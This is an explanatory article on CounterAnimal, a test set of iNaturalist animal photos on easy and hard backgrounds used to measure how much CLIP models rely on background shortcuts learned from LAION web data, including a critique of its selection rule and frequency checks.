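# Test sets for the animal-background correlations that CLIP learns from web data

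## Web-trained CLIP models, animal photos and background shortcuts

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI introduced in 2021, is a method for training models to match pictures with text. The models are also called CLIP. They learn from hundreds of millions or billions of web pictures, each paired with its accompanying text. They can then classify photos without further training by choosing the best-fitting name from a list.

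Web photos tend to show polar bears on snow and flamingos in water, so a model that matches pictures with text may come to treat the snow or water as evidence for the animal. Several test sets measure how much models do this. In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) introduced CounterAnimal, the one aimed most directly at CLIP. It contains photos of 45 kinds of animal, each against two kinds of background. They reported that accuracy drops more between the two backgrounds for CLIP models than for ordinary image classifiers, which was surprising because CLIP had a reputation for coping unusually well with unfamiliar pictures.

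### How CLIP learns and classifies

A CLIP model has an image encoder, which turns a picture into a vector (a list of numbers), and a text encoder, which turns text into a vector of the same length. Cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, measures how well the picture and text match. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained both encoders together on 400 million image-text pairs. Each training step takes a batch of N pairs (N was 32,768) and computes the similarity of every image with every text. The resulting N × N table holds N true pairs and N² − N false ones. For image i, the similarities s become probabilities:

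p(text j | image i) = exp(s_ij / τ) / Σ_k exp(s_ik / τ)

The temperature τ is a learned number that sets how much small differences in similarity count. The loss for image i is −log p(text i | image i), which is small only when the image is clearly more similar to its own text than to the other 32,767. The same loss is calculated for each text against all the images, and training lowers the average of the two losses. The procedure doesn't mark which part of the picture the text describes, so anything visible that helps identify the right text lowers the loss, including the background.

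To classify a photo with CLIP, someone writes a prompt for each class, such as "A photo of a polar bear." The text encoder turns each prompt into a vector, the image encoder does the same for the photo, and CLIP picks the class whose prompt has the highest cosine similarity to the photo. If the polar bear prompt scores 0.30 and the Arctic fox prompt 0.27, CLIP picks polar bear. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because the model gets no training on the task. The wording of the prompt matters a little. Radford and colleagues gained 1.3 points on ImageNet, a standard image recognition test, by using "A photo of a {label}." instead of the bare class name. Their best model reached 76.2% on ImageNet, matching an older network trained on its 1.28 million labelled photos. A background causes an error only when it changes which prompt scores highest.

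A CLIP model's backbone is the architecture and size of its image encoder. Most backbones in the CounterAnimal results are Vision Transformers (ViTs), which split an image into square patches. In a name such as ViT-B/32, B is the size of the network and 32 is the width of each patch in pixels, so ViT-L/14 is a larger network with smaller patches.

### Web captions and ImageNet labels

OpenAI released its CLIP models but not the images it trained them on. Outside researchers mostly use LAION, a family of open collections of web images with their captions. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) describes them in detail. The team started from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and extracted every image with alt-text, the text a page's author supplies for screen readers or for when the image fails to load. They dropped texts under 5 characters and images under 5 kilobytes.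 They then used OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/32 to compare each remaining image with its text, and removed English pairs with a cosine similarity below 0.28 (0.26 for other languages). This last step cut 50 billion pairs to just under 6 billion. The 2.32 billion pairs with English text are called LAION-2B. LAION-400M is a smaller subset, the same size as OpenAI's private collection, and CLIP models trained on it match or come close to OpenAI's.

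LAION's filter may strengthen background correlations. If OpenAI's model gave photos of polar bears on grass lower similarity to their captions than those on snow, the filter would discard a larger share of the grass photos, and snow backgrounds would be more common among polar bear photos in LAION than on the web. This is an inference from how the filter works, not a measurement.

Alt-text often describes images loosely. According to *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), a large share of websites ignore the accessibility guidelines for writing it. One LAION picture, the first result in a search for a dog rolling in the snow at sunset, has the caption "sun snow dog", in which two of the three words describe the setting.

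ImageNet-1K, the usual training set for image classifiers before CLIP, contains photos from Flickr and other search engines (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, 2014). Paid workers gave each photo one of 1,000 labels. Many of the labels are animals, including 118 dog breeds by the count in *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021). Below, "ImageNet-trained model" means a classifier trained on these labels. It produces a score for each of the 1,000 classes, and training raises the score of the correct one.

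Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, traced 463,622 ImageNet photos back to Flickr and recovered the text their owners had posted. One photo has the ImageNet label "drake", but its owner titled it "Reflected Duck" and gave it tags that include "lake", "water" and "bird". Training on the label ties the whole picture, including the water, to one class, whereas training on the caption ties it to several words, some of them about the place.

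It isn't obvious whether training on captions or on labels should cause more trouble with backgrounds. A caption that mentions the lake gives the text encoder a separate word for the water, which could help CLIP distinguish the bird from the lake but could also lead it to associate "duck" with "lake". If nearly all the drakes in ImageNet are swimming, a classifier trained on labels can use the water just as easily.

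### Spurious features

A spurious feature correlates with a class in the training data but does not define it. Snow is the usual example for polar bears. Most photos of polar bears may well show snow, but a polar bear on grass is still a polar bear. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes the correlation, which is a property of the data, from the shortcut, which appears only when a model bases its decisions on that correlation. A collection full of polar bears on snow therefore does not prove that a model trained on it relies on snow. Establishing that requires testing the model on polar bears without snow.

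*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of cows on grass. A network that learned from cows on pasture can fail to recognise a cow on a beach, and can label an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. People also use context, and recognise objects faster where they expect them, but missing context hurts their recognition much less. Some use of the background is reasonable, since snow does make a polar bear more likely, but it becomes a fault when the background outweighs a clearly visible animal.

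Animals and backgrounds are likely to be correlated in web data for several reasons. Animals live in particular habitats, so part of the correlation exists before anyone takes a photo. People then choose which photos to take and post, and they probably favor a polar bear on an ice floe over one in a muddy enclosure. Captions also contribute, whether they name the place ("sun snow dog") or leave it out. If a photo of a bear in snow is captioned only "polar bear", the words could refer to either the bear or the snow. More data doesn't fix this on its own, because a dataset ten times as large, gathered in the same way, repeats the same pattern. Geirhos and colleagues warned in 2020 that shortcuts persist even when datasets grow by orders of magnitude.

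### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

Before CounterAnimal, the best-known test of animal backgrounds was Waterbirds. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced it, combining two existing datasets. The researchers cut birds out of photos in one, using the outlines supplied with it, and pasted them onto scenes from the other, a collection of photographs of places. They labeled seabirds and waterfowl "waterbird" and all other birds "landbird". The water scenes were oceans and natural lakes, and the land scenes were bamboo and broadleaf forests.

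In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds have water behind them and 95% of the landbirds have land, so only 56 of the 4,795 pictures show a waterbird on land. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, which provides enough pictures of the rare combinations to measure accuracy on them.

Two labels and two backgrounds make four groups, and worst-group accuracy is a model's accuracy on the group it handles worst. It is useful because an average can hide poor accuracy on a small group. Suppose a model gets every bird right on its usual background but only 60% right on the unusual one. If the average weights the groups by their share of the training set, as Sagawa and colleagues' does, it comes to 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 60 = 98%. In their experiments, a ResNet-50, a common image network, scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group after ordinary training.

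Waterbirds gives its creators full control over the background, but it is less realistic because the birds are pasted in, there are only two classes, and the researchers chose the 95% correlation themselves. Three landbird species are also mislabeled as waterbirds, which *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) corrects before re-running its tests. In its original form, Waterbirds measures whether a model learns a planted shortcut while training on the Waterbirds images, not which correlations a CLIP model has already learned from web data.

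### Effective robustness

CLIP's good reputation rests on another kind of measurement. Researchers take a model's accuracy on an ordinary test set, usually ImageNet's, and compare it with accuracy on a shifted one, such as sketches of the same objects or photos collected some years later. Simply ranking models by shifted accuracy would mislead, because a model that is better at everything also does better there. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore fitted a line through the results of ordinary ImageNet-trained models. The line predicts shifted accuracy from ordinary accuracy, and effective robustness is whatever a model achieves beyond the prediction:

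ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is the ordinary accuracy of model f, acc₂ its shifted accuracy, and β the fitted line. (The fit uses accuracies on a logit scale, ln(x / (1 − x)), on which the points lie closer to a straight line.)

In an invented example, the line predicts 58% on the shifted set for a model that scores 70% on the ordinary set, and 70% for a model that scores 80%. Model A scores 70% on the ordinary set and 66% on the shifted set, so its effective robustness is +8 points. Model B scores 80% and 71%, so its effective robustness is only +1. B is more accurate on both sets, but A exceeds its predicted accuracy by more. The predicted drop is 12 points at A's ordinary accuracy and 10 at B's. A smaller drop can therefore come from higher accuracy alone, which also complicates comparisons on CounterAnimal.

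Radford and colleagues tested zero-shot CLIP models on seven shifted test sets and found that they closed up to 75% of the gap between ImageNet accuracy and shifted accuracy. To find the source of this advantage, Fang and colleagues trained one model on ImageNet photos with the recovered Flickr text and another on the same photos with labels. The model trained with text was no more robust, so they attributed CLIP's advantage to the more diverse images in its training data.

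Effective robustness has weaknesses as a measure. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) shows that for some shifts, accuracy on the shifted test set does not follow a straight-line relationship with accuracy on the ordinary one. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) reports that using ImageNet as the only ordinary test set can exaggerate CLIP's advantage, because ImageNet matches the training data of ImageNet-trained models but not CLIP's. It proposes predicting accuracy under shift from several ordinary test sets at once.

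### Tests built around ImageNet

Wang and colleagues object that most shifted test sets were built with ImageNet-trained models in mind, and so expose the shortcuts that those models learn. The clearest case is ImageNet-A, whose makers downloaded a large number of labelled photos and kept those that an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 misclassified. Because of this selection, models less accurate than the ResNet-50 scored close to chance on ImageNet-A in Taori and colleagues' analysis, while accuracy rose steeply among more accurate models. The objection applies less directly to ImageNetV2, which repeats ImageNet's original collection process, and ImageNet-Sketch, which consists of drawings. Neither was defined by a model's mistakes, though both take ImageNet as their starting point. Wang and colleagues add that CLIP's training data may already include the pictures in these older tests.

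Radford and colleagues reasoned in 2021 that a zero-shot model should not be able to exploit patterns specific to ImageNet, since it never trained on ImageNet. In a footnote, they cautioned that it could still exploit spurious correlations present in both its own training data and the test set. Snow behind polar bears is a good candidate, because it is likely to be common in both web photos and ImageNet. A test set where polar bears usually appear on snow would not reveal that a model relies on the background.

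Wang and colleagues asked whether a test could measure how far CLIP relies on shortcuts it learned from web data. For their test set, CounterAnimal, they chose backgrounds based on the accuracy of a CLIP ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M. That model recognises 97.62% of the polar bears on snow and 70.91% of those on grass. Some of that gap may come from the selection, because they used the same model to choose the two backgrounds.

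## How the CounterAnimal photos were collected and split

Wang and colleagues chose two backgrounds for each animal, such as snow and grass for the polar bear, in four steps. They downloaded photos, removed the unsuitable ones, labelled the background of each remaining photo by hand, and kept the two backgrounds on which a CLIP model did best and worst. They described this procedure in the paper's first version, *Do CLIPs Always Generalize Better than ImageNet Models?* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024), and kept it in the version published at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference.

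### Photos from iNaturalist

The photos come from iNaturalist, a website and app where people post pictures of wild animals and plants with the species name. The researchers searched it for the animal names among the 1,000 ImageNet classes and downloaded the latest 300 to 800 photos for each name, using only pictures whose licence allows non-commercial reuse. They used the search name as each photo's class.

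Recent photos are less likely than the pictures in older test sets to be in LAION, which was complete by 2022. But if people post hundreds of red fox photos a month, the latest 800 may all come from one season, and the season affects whether a fox stands on grass or on snow.

The researchers then went through the photos by hand and removed four kinds:

- photos that did not show the animal they had searched for;
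- photos with severe corruption;
- photos that contained more than one class of object;
- photos in which the animal was not in a prominent position.

Each of these faults could cause an error unrelated to the background. For example, if a photo of a coyote is labeled "red fox", a model that correctly answers "coyote" is marked wrong.

*Bringing the Context Back into Object Recognition, Robustly* (2024), which covers CounterAnimal among several similar datasets, reports that many duplicate images and images with no visible animal remained after cleaning. Duplicates make one photo count several times. Photos with no visible animal are a bigger problem, because a model can get them right only by using the background. If some of them are in the easy group, they raise accuracy there for the models that rely most on the background.

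### Labelling the backgrounds

Members of the research team gave each remaining photo one of 14 background labels: ground, water, earth, sand, snow, grass, human, sky, road, rock, shrub, indoor, tree or outdoor. "Human" mostly means someone is holding the animal, and the label appears as "hand" in one of the paper's tables.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the background categories overlap. "Earth" and "ground" are hard to tell apart, and the black swan's hard background is "earth" in one table and "ground" in another. "Outdoor" could describe most of the photos in the set. The researchers kept the labels distinct within each class, but not across the whole set. This is enough for comparing scorpions indoors with scorpions outdoors, but combining results by background, for instance to measure how models do on "earth" in general, is risky.

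CounterAnimal uses real, unedited photos, so some background labels may also reflect the animal's pose, size or visibility. For example, a flamingo with only sky behind it is probably flying, so its outline differs from that of a flamingo standing in water, and it may be further from the camera. Waterbirds avoids this problem by pasting the birds onto backgrounds.

### The selection rule

To choose among the labelled backgrounds, the researchers used a CLIP ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M. The model classified every photo zero-shot, with the prompt "A photo of [label]." and all 1,000 ImageNet class names as candidates. Only the exact class counts as correct, so labelling a mink "otter" is an error.

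The researchers then calculated the model's accuracy separately for each background within a class. If acc(c, b) is its accuracy on photos of class c with background b, the gap for the class is

gap(c) = max_b acc(c, b) − min_b acc(c, b)

A class stays in the test set if its accuracy differs by more than 5 percentage points between the background with the highest accuracy and the one with the lowest. Photos on the first background become the class's easy group, and photos on the second become its hard group. The test set excludes all other photos.

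For example, if the model gets 80% right on grass, 74% on rock, 71% near trees and 66% on roads for some class, the gap between the highest and lowest accuracy is 14 points, so the researchers keep the class. They put the grass photos in the easy group and the road photos in the hard group, and discard the rock and tree photos. If accuracy were instead 76% on roads and 77% near trees, rock would have the lowest accuracy. The gap would be 6 points, and the researchers would still keep the class, with rock as its hard background.

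Wang and colleagues chose the backgrounds using a model trained on LAION, without consulting LAION's images or captions. They looked up how often the chosen backgrounds appear in LAION only afterwards, as a check. A low score on grass is therefore only indirect evidence that the training data has few polar bears on grass. The inference is reasonable, but accuracy can also fall because the animal is small, half hidden or the same color as its surroundings.

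People labelled the backgrounds in the photos before anyone measured CLIP's accuracy, and the CounterAnimal researchers used that accuracy only to choose among the existing labels. *Bringing the Context Back into Object Recognition, Robustly* gives the opposite order, saying that the researchers checked CLIP's accuracy on the images and then identified the backgrounds where it was low. The CounterAnimal paper is better evidence on this point because it is the researchers' own account. The order matters because labelling the backgrounds afterwards would have let the researchers pick whichever labels best fitted CLIP's errors.

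Wang and colleagues fault earlier collections of CLIP failures for depending heavily on the models used to find the failures, and for covering only particular classes or backbones. CounterAnimal also depends partly on the model used to build it. People decided what the backgrounds were, but Wang and colleagues used one model to select which backgrounds to compare, and using another would have produced different pairs for some animals.

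### The 45 classes

The procedure left 45 classes with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photos, or about 159 and 132 per class on average. By a count of the published list, 14 are birds, 14 are mammals, 11 are reptiles or amphibians, and 6 are insects, spiders and similar animals. The table gives nine of the classes, with the selecting model's accuracy on each group. The first five are the paper's examples, and the rest come from its class-by-class results.

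| Animal | Easy background | Hard background | Accuracy on easy (%) | Accuracy on hard (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polar bear ("ice bear" in ImageNet) | snow | grass | 97.62 | 70.91 | 26.71 |
| Vulture | sky | tree | 87.76 | 41.84 | 45.92 |
| Dung beetle | earth | hand | 56.92 | 17.02 | 39.90 |
| Black swan | water | earth | 93.63 | 68.87 | 24.76 |
| Flamingo | water | sky | 79.70 | 55.45 | 24.25 |
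| Water snake | water | ground | 68.87 | 1.23 | 67.65 |
| Scorpion | indoor | outdoor | 29.11 | 4.17 | 24.95 |
| Mink | grass | water | 18.18 | 0.00 | 18.18 |
| King snake | earth | grass | 32.46 | 22.45 | 10.01 |

The polar bear percentages are consistent with 126 photos on snow and 110 on grass, which would mean that the model missed 3 bears on snow and 32 on grass. Water snakes have the largest drop in the set. King snakes have the smallest, at 10 points, which is twice the 5 points the rule requires. Either no class had a drop between 5 and 10 points, or the researchers applied a stricter limit than the one they describe.

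The easy background for each class is the one on which the selecting model is most accurate, but that accuracy can still be low. It is below 50% for nine of the 45 classes, and below 20% for minks.

No background is easy or hard for every animal. Grass is the easy background for 15 classes, including lions and cheetahs, and the hard one for 11, including Arctic foxes and polar bears. The model does better on ptarmigans in snow than on grass, and the opposite is true for prairie chickens, a similar game bird. This is consistent with the model associating each bird with a particular place, because grass would lower accuracy for both birds if it simply made photos harder to classify. Trees fit this explanation less well, since they are the hard background for ten classes and the easy one for only two (cockatoos and cicadas), perhaps because leaves and branches hide the animal.

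The 45 classes are not representative of animals in general. None of ImageNet's many dog breeds is in CounterAnimal, probably because people use iNaturalist to post photos of wild animals. More importantly, the selection removed any animal that the selecting model recognised about equally well on every background. The average accuracy drop over the remaining classes therefore describes animals whose background affected that model, and would very likely be smaller over all the animals the researchers started with.

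Because the groups differ in size, Wang and colleagues calculate accuracy for each class first and then average over the classes, so that each animal counts equally. The drop for the whole set is the average of the 45 class drops:

drop = (1/45) Σ_c [acc(c, easy) − acc(c, hard)]

Every class appears in both groups and counts equally in the average, so an animal that is difficult regardless of background lowers both accuracies. A drop in accuracy between the groups therefore can't come from one group having more photos of difficult animals, as it could if every photo counted equally.

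### From "common" and "counter" to "easy" and "hard"

In the March 2024 version of the paper, Wang and colleagues called the photos on the model's best background the "common" group and described them as animals on frequently appearing backgrounds. They called the photos on its worst background the "counter" group, with backgrounds that were less common but still plausible. NeurIPS first listed the paper as *Do CLIP Models Always Generalize Better than ImageNet Models?*, with the same group names. In the final version, dated November 2024 and titled *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang and colleagues renamed the groups "easy" and "hard".

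The renaming changed what the group names imply, but not the selection rule or the accuracy figures. The old name "common" implied that a background occurs often, but nobody had measured frequency to form the groups. The new names, "easy" and "hard", describe what the researchers did measure, which was the accuracy of one model with one prompt. Whether the easy backgrounds are also the frequent ones is a separate question.

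The difference is clearest for scorpions and centipedes. Both have "indoor" as their easy background, which few people would call their usual habitat. People may tend to photograph them there, or the animals may be easier to see on a bare floor. The selection rule can't distinguish these explanations.

The new title also shifts the emphasis. The old one was a question about whether CLIP models generalise better than ImageNet-trained ones, and according to the first abstract, ImageNet-trained models are more robust. The final abstract states more cautiously that the spurious features in CounterAnimal affect many kinds of CLIP models but have limited influence on ImageNet-trained models. The body of the paper still reports that ImageNet-trained models are more robust on this test set.

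Other researchers have been slow to adopt the new names. *SwordBench* (2026) calls the groups "common" and "uncommon" and describes the common one as animals in their typical habitat. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) calls the backgrounds stereotypical and atypical. It uses the photos to build classification tasks in which each of two similar animals appears on only one background during training, such as one on snow and the other on grass. These tasks only require the backgrounds to differ, so the old description does little harm there. The description matters more when someone reads a drop in performance on CounterAnimal as the effect of moving an animal out of its natural surroundings. CounterAnimal's own project page still uses the old group names and the title *Do CLIPs Always Generalize Better than ImageNet Models?*

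### Limits the authors state

Besides noting the overlapping backgrounds, Wang and colleagues suggest improving the set by making it larger, adding sources other than iNaturalist, including subjects other than animals, and going beyond ImageNet benchmarks.

All the photos in CounterAnimal come from iNaturalist, whose users mostly record animals they come across outdoors. CLIP's web training data is more varied and includes, for example, polar bears in zoos, as toys and in cartoons, so CounterAnimal tests models on only one of the many kinds of picture they trained on. A model that does badly on wildlife snapshots in general will also score badly here, but that alone would lower accuracy on both groups and would not necessarily widen the drop between them.

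Background shortcuts also occur with objects other than animals. *Bringing the Context Back into Object Recognition, Robustly* includes a test set of 226 photos that show objects in unusual settings, such as a volleyball on snow. Animals are convenient to study first because their habitats make the correlations strong and easy to guess, but for the same reason the accuracy drops on CounterAnimal may not carry over to furniture or tools.

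Some ImageNet labels, such as "vulture" and "bulbul", cover many bird species, so photos in one class can differ a good deal. Models must choose among all 1,000 labels, including several kinds of snake that a non-specialist would struggle to tell apart. This may be one reason why the selecting model recognises only 22% of hognose snakes and 32% of king snakes even on their easy backgrounds, although it gets more than two thirds of water snakes and garter snakes right on theirs. ImageNet-trained models learned to choose among exactly these 1,000 classes, whereas a CLIP model has to match each photo to a label that may have been rare in its training captions.

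## Whether the easy backgrounds are the common ones in LAION

If the selecting model does best on the backgrounds that were most common in its training data, LAION should have many more photos of polar bears on snow than on grass. Wang and colleagues tested this in an appendix by searching LAION for the animals and counting the backgrounds in the results.

### The counts

Wang and colleagues searched LAION with Have I Been Trained, a website that the company Spawning AI set up so that artists could look for their own work in the dataset. Visitors can search by keyword or image, according to The Decoder's *A new website makes AI training images searchable*. For each class name, the researchers took the 100 most relevant images and counted how many showed the easy background and how many showed the hard one. They left out cartoons, irrelevant or corrupted images, and images with several kinds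 of animal or an ambiguous background.

The paper's text mentions 10 classes, but its results table has 44 rows, one for every class except the common iguana. By a count of those rows, the easy background is more frequent for 36 animals and the hard one for 7, with a tie for the mink. If the groups were unrelated to frequency, the split would be close to even, so 36 to 7 is very unlikely to be chance.

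Two of the 36 compare the wrong backgrounds. The vulture photos in CounterAnimal have sky as the easy background and trees as the hard one, but the researchers counted grass (9 images) and sky (1). The loggerhead turtle's hard background is ground, but they counted grass. The table below lists these two separately and groups the other 42 by how clear the result is. Each pair of numbers gives the image count for the easy background, then for the hard one.

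| Result | Number of animals | Counts (easy–hard) |
|---|---|---|
| Easy background at least twice as frequent | 21 | African hunting dog 78–3, prairie chicken 61–1, whiptail lizard 58–2, dung beetle 52–0, cockatoo 51–14, agama 50–8, tarantula 41–6, black grouse 41–3, hyena 36–8, hognose snake 34–14, water ouzel 31–4, ostrich 30–0, bittern 28–9, cheetah 26–2, red fox 24–4, bighorn sheep 20–3, pelican 19–4, polar bear 17–1, otter 14–3, black swan 13–0, cicada 13–0 |
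| Easy background more frequent, but less than twice | 8 | harvestman 40–27, garter snake 36–28, black stork 35–20, water snake 34–29, bullfrog 28–19, king snake 24–21, sea lion 22–19, crocodile 15–8 |
| Hard background more frequent | 4 | Arctic fox 23–26, ptarmigan 13–15, brambling 9–17, beaver 6–7 |
| Fewer than ten images in total | 9 | echidna 9–0, bulbul 5–3, box turtle 5–3, lion 4–2, scorpion 2–4, centipede 1–4, mink 1–1, flamingo 1–0, jaguar 0–3 |
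| Backgrounds differ from CounterAnimal's | 2 | vulture 9–1, loggerhead turtle 8–0 |

Half of the animals therefore fit the researchers' expectation well. For the eight in the second group, the differences are small enough (24 to 21 for the king snake, for example) that another 100 images might reverse some of the results.

The counts are small because most of the images were unusable or showed some other background. Across the 44 animals, the two backgrounds account for 1,413 of 4,400 images, or about a third. Only one of the 100 flamingo images qualified. Some animal names have other meanings, so a search for "jaguar" or "mink" probably returns cars and coats too.

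Wang and colleagues conclude that the hard photos generally show backgrounds that are uncommon in CLIP's training data. Arctic foxes and ptarmigans are exceptions. They appeared on grass slightly more often than on snow, even though the model used for selection does better on snow. Both animals are usually white in winter and brown or grey in summer. The model may be less accurate on grass because the animal looks different there, or because the model learned the name mainly from white animals.

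Frequency also doesn't explain the size of the accuracy drops very well. Dung beetles fit the pattern, with 52 images on earth, none on a hand, and a drop of 40 points. But the drop for water snakes is 68 points, and the search returned 34 of them in water and 29 on the ground. If the search results are representative, a shortage of water snakes on the ground can't account for that drop. One possible cause is that the word "water" in the prompt brings its vector closer to pictures of water, regardless of how many pictures of water snakes in water the model was trained on. The model may also mistake water snakes on the ground for other snakes.

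### How the search tool picks its images

Have I Been Trained runs on clip-retrieval, an open-source program that searches an index of CLIP vectors for the images in LAION. A search for "ostrich" returns the images whose vectors are closest to the word's vector. *NamedMask* (2022) used LAION's own search page in this way to download the 500 images most similar to each category name.

The tool therefore ranks images by the same kind of similarity that CLIP uses to classify them, which makes the check partly circular. If CLIP associates polar bears with snow, bears on snow will score higher for "polar bear" and take up more of the first 100 results, regardless of their share of LAION.

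An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose LAION has 10,000 photos of some animal, 5,000 on snow and 5,000 on grass. Within each group, the photos' similarity scores with the animal's name are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.02, and the mean is 0.30 for snow and 0.28 for grass. About 95 of the 100 highest-scoring photos would then show snow. Someone who counted only those 100 would wrongly conclude that snow was nineteen times as common as grass.

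The circularity is only partial. Similarity to one name doesn't determine whether a photo is classified correctly, because that also depends on how well the photo matches the other 999 names. The index also probably uses a different model from the selecting one, although Wang and colleagues don't say which. And the hard background had the higher count for several animals, which would be unlikely if the search simply reproduced the selecting model's preferences. The ostrich count of 30 to 0 shows that CLIP's best matches for "ostrich" include many birds on bare ground and none in water, but it still can't be read as an estimate of proportions in LAION.

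LAION's *CLIP-RETRIEVAL UPDATE* suggests using an index like this to find similar images or to check which images a prompt retrieves. Both searches return the best matches, not the representative sample needed to count backgrounds.

Duplicates may distort the counts as well. *From LAION-5B to LAION-EO* (2023) describes using clip-retrieval to find up to 100 similar LAION images for each of 3,456 satellite photos. Removing duplicates, images that were too small, and images that were no longer available left 28,572, about 11 for each satellite photo that returned any. Wang and colleagues don't list duplicates among the images they excluded. If they kept them, one popular stock photo of an ostrich could account for several of the 30.

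The search also covered LAION-5B, but the model used to select the backgrounds was trained only on LAION-400M. If LAION-400M were a random sample of LAION-5B, only about 7 of every 100 images found would have been in the model's training data. More than half of LAION-5B's pairs have text that is not in English or whose language could not be identified. Background frequencies may well be similar in the two collections, since both come from the same web archive and went through similar filters, but the search doesn't establish that.

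Selecting photos by caption could give a better sample. *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data* (2024) uses LAIONet, a subset of LAION-400M whose captions match ImageNet class names. The largest version in that study has 3.26 million pairs. To remove mismatches, such as a car captioned "jaguar", LAIONet excludes captions that are too dissimilar to the definition of the class. CLIP's text encoder makes this comparison without using the image, so a snow background can't make a photo more likely to be included at this step. Someone could label the backgrounds of 100 random polar bear photos from this subset by hand. The result would still reflect LAION's original filter, which did compare images with captions, but it would avoid the bias towards the top of a ranking.

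### Counting words in captions

Counting words in the captions takes less work than examining the images. If "flamingo" and "water" appear together in many captions, the pictures probably show flamingos in water.

*VL-Taboo* (2022) had already counted single class names this way, searching the LAION-400M captions for the names of birds, other animals and ImageNet classes. It required a space before each name and a space or punctuation mark after it, so that "catbird" would not count as "cat", and it allowed for plurals. It assumed that classes named in more captions also appear in more images.

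Counting pairs of words raises a further problem, because common words appear alongside everything. The usual correction is pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two words occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

PMI(a, b) = ln [ p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b)) ]

Here p(a) is the share of captions that contain word a, and p(a, b) is the share that contain both a and b. PMI is 0 if the words occur together as often as expected by chance, positive if they do so more often, and negative if less often.

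In the following invented example, a collection has 1,000,000 captions, of which 1,000 contain "flamingo".

| Other word | Captions with that word | Captions with both, expected by chance | Captions with both, actual | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| water | 20,000 | 20 | 200 | ln 10 = 2.30 |
| pink | 100,000 | 100 | 200 | ln 2 = 0.69 |
| grass | 10,000 | 10 | 2 | ln 0.2 = −1.61 |

"Water" and "pink" each appear with "flamingo" in 200 captions, but "pink" is five times as common overall, so it is less strongly associated with flamingos than "water" is. "Grass" appears with "flamingo" a fifth as often as chance would predict. A test set based on these counts would use grass as the uncommon background.

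### Word pairs and CLIP's accuracy

Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, tested whether PMI in LAION-400M captions predicts CLIP's accuracy. They removed very common words such as "the", reduced the others to their dictionary forms, and kept those that occurred more than 10,000 times. This left 21,718 words. They then computed the PMI of every pair, adding a small constant to the counts so that pairs which never occurred together still had a value. (Their formula divides by the number of words where the standard one divides by the number of captions. This shifts every PMI by the same amount and doesn't affect the ranking.)

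They next built a test set, GenPairs, from word pairs in which one word named an ImageNet class, such as "broom", and the other did not. They chose 200,000 pairs that covered the whole range of PMI, including some whose words never appear together in LAION-400M. A language model wrote a caption for each pair, and the image generator Flux.1-dev made a picture from the caption. CLIP had to name the ImageNet class in the picture.

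The tested model was a CLIP ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M, the same backbone and training data as CounterAnimal's selecting model. Accuracy was 14 percentage points higher for the 5% of pictures with the highest PMI than for the 5% with the lowest. The correlation between PMI and accuracy was 0.97, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line increase. When PMI was averaged over all the word pairs in each picture's caption, the gap was 18 points and the correlation was 0.99.

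Correlations that high were almost certainly computed over groups of pictures, because CLIP gets any single picture either right or wrong. Average accuracy rises steadily with PMI, but PMI leaves most individual errors unexplained. If it explained most of them, the gap between the two extremes would be much larger than 14 points.

Qu and Xie acknowledge that the generated pictures are a weakness. The image generator also learned from existing pictures, so it may draw unusual combinations badly. If a broom in a strange setting looks less like a broom, accuracy will fall for reasons unrelated to CLIP's training data. Qu and Xie looked at examples and found the unusual ones realistic.

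The same paper's ImageNet-Paste test uses real photos. Each ImageNet photo had a small generated picture of another object pasted in at a random position, covering at most a tenth of the photo. The main object stayed the same, and only the relationship between its name and the pasted object's name varied. Accuracy again rose with PMI, with a gap of 10 points and a correlation of 0.75. This is better evidence than GenPairs that the pairing itself matters, since a poorly drawn main object can't be the cause. It still doesn't test backgrounds, because a small pasted object is an extra thing in the scene, while snow or grass usually surrounds the animal.

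Larger CLIP models trained on the same data did only slightly better on GenPairs. The gap fell from 14.8 points for ViT-B/32 to 13.4 for EVA01-g/14, the largest of the four models.

Another of Qu and Xie's results is relevant to the mismatch between LAION-5B and LAION-400M. They tested two versions of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures using a CLIP image encoder. One version used an encoder trained on LAION-400M, and the other used OpenAI's. The LAION-400M word counts predicted the accuracy of both. On questions about text in pictures, the accuracy gap between high-PMI and low-PMI questions was 15 points with the LAION encoder and 10 points with OpenAI's, and the correlations were 0.70 and 0.76. The word pairings in OpenAI's private data therefore seem to resemble LAION's, and if they do, two collections from the LAION family probably resemble each other too.

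### What captions leave out

Qu and Xie assume that the words in a caption represent what the image shows, and they note that checking this would require people to label the images. The assumption is reasonable for objects but doubtful for backgrounds, which captions seldom mention. Someone who posts a photo of a polar bear on snow has little reason to write "snow", since readers expect it, but might well write "grass" if the bear were on grass. Word counts could therefore make the usual background look rarer than it is and the unusual one look more common.

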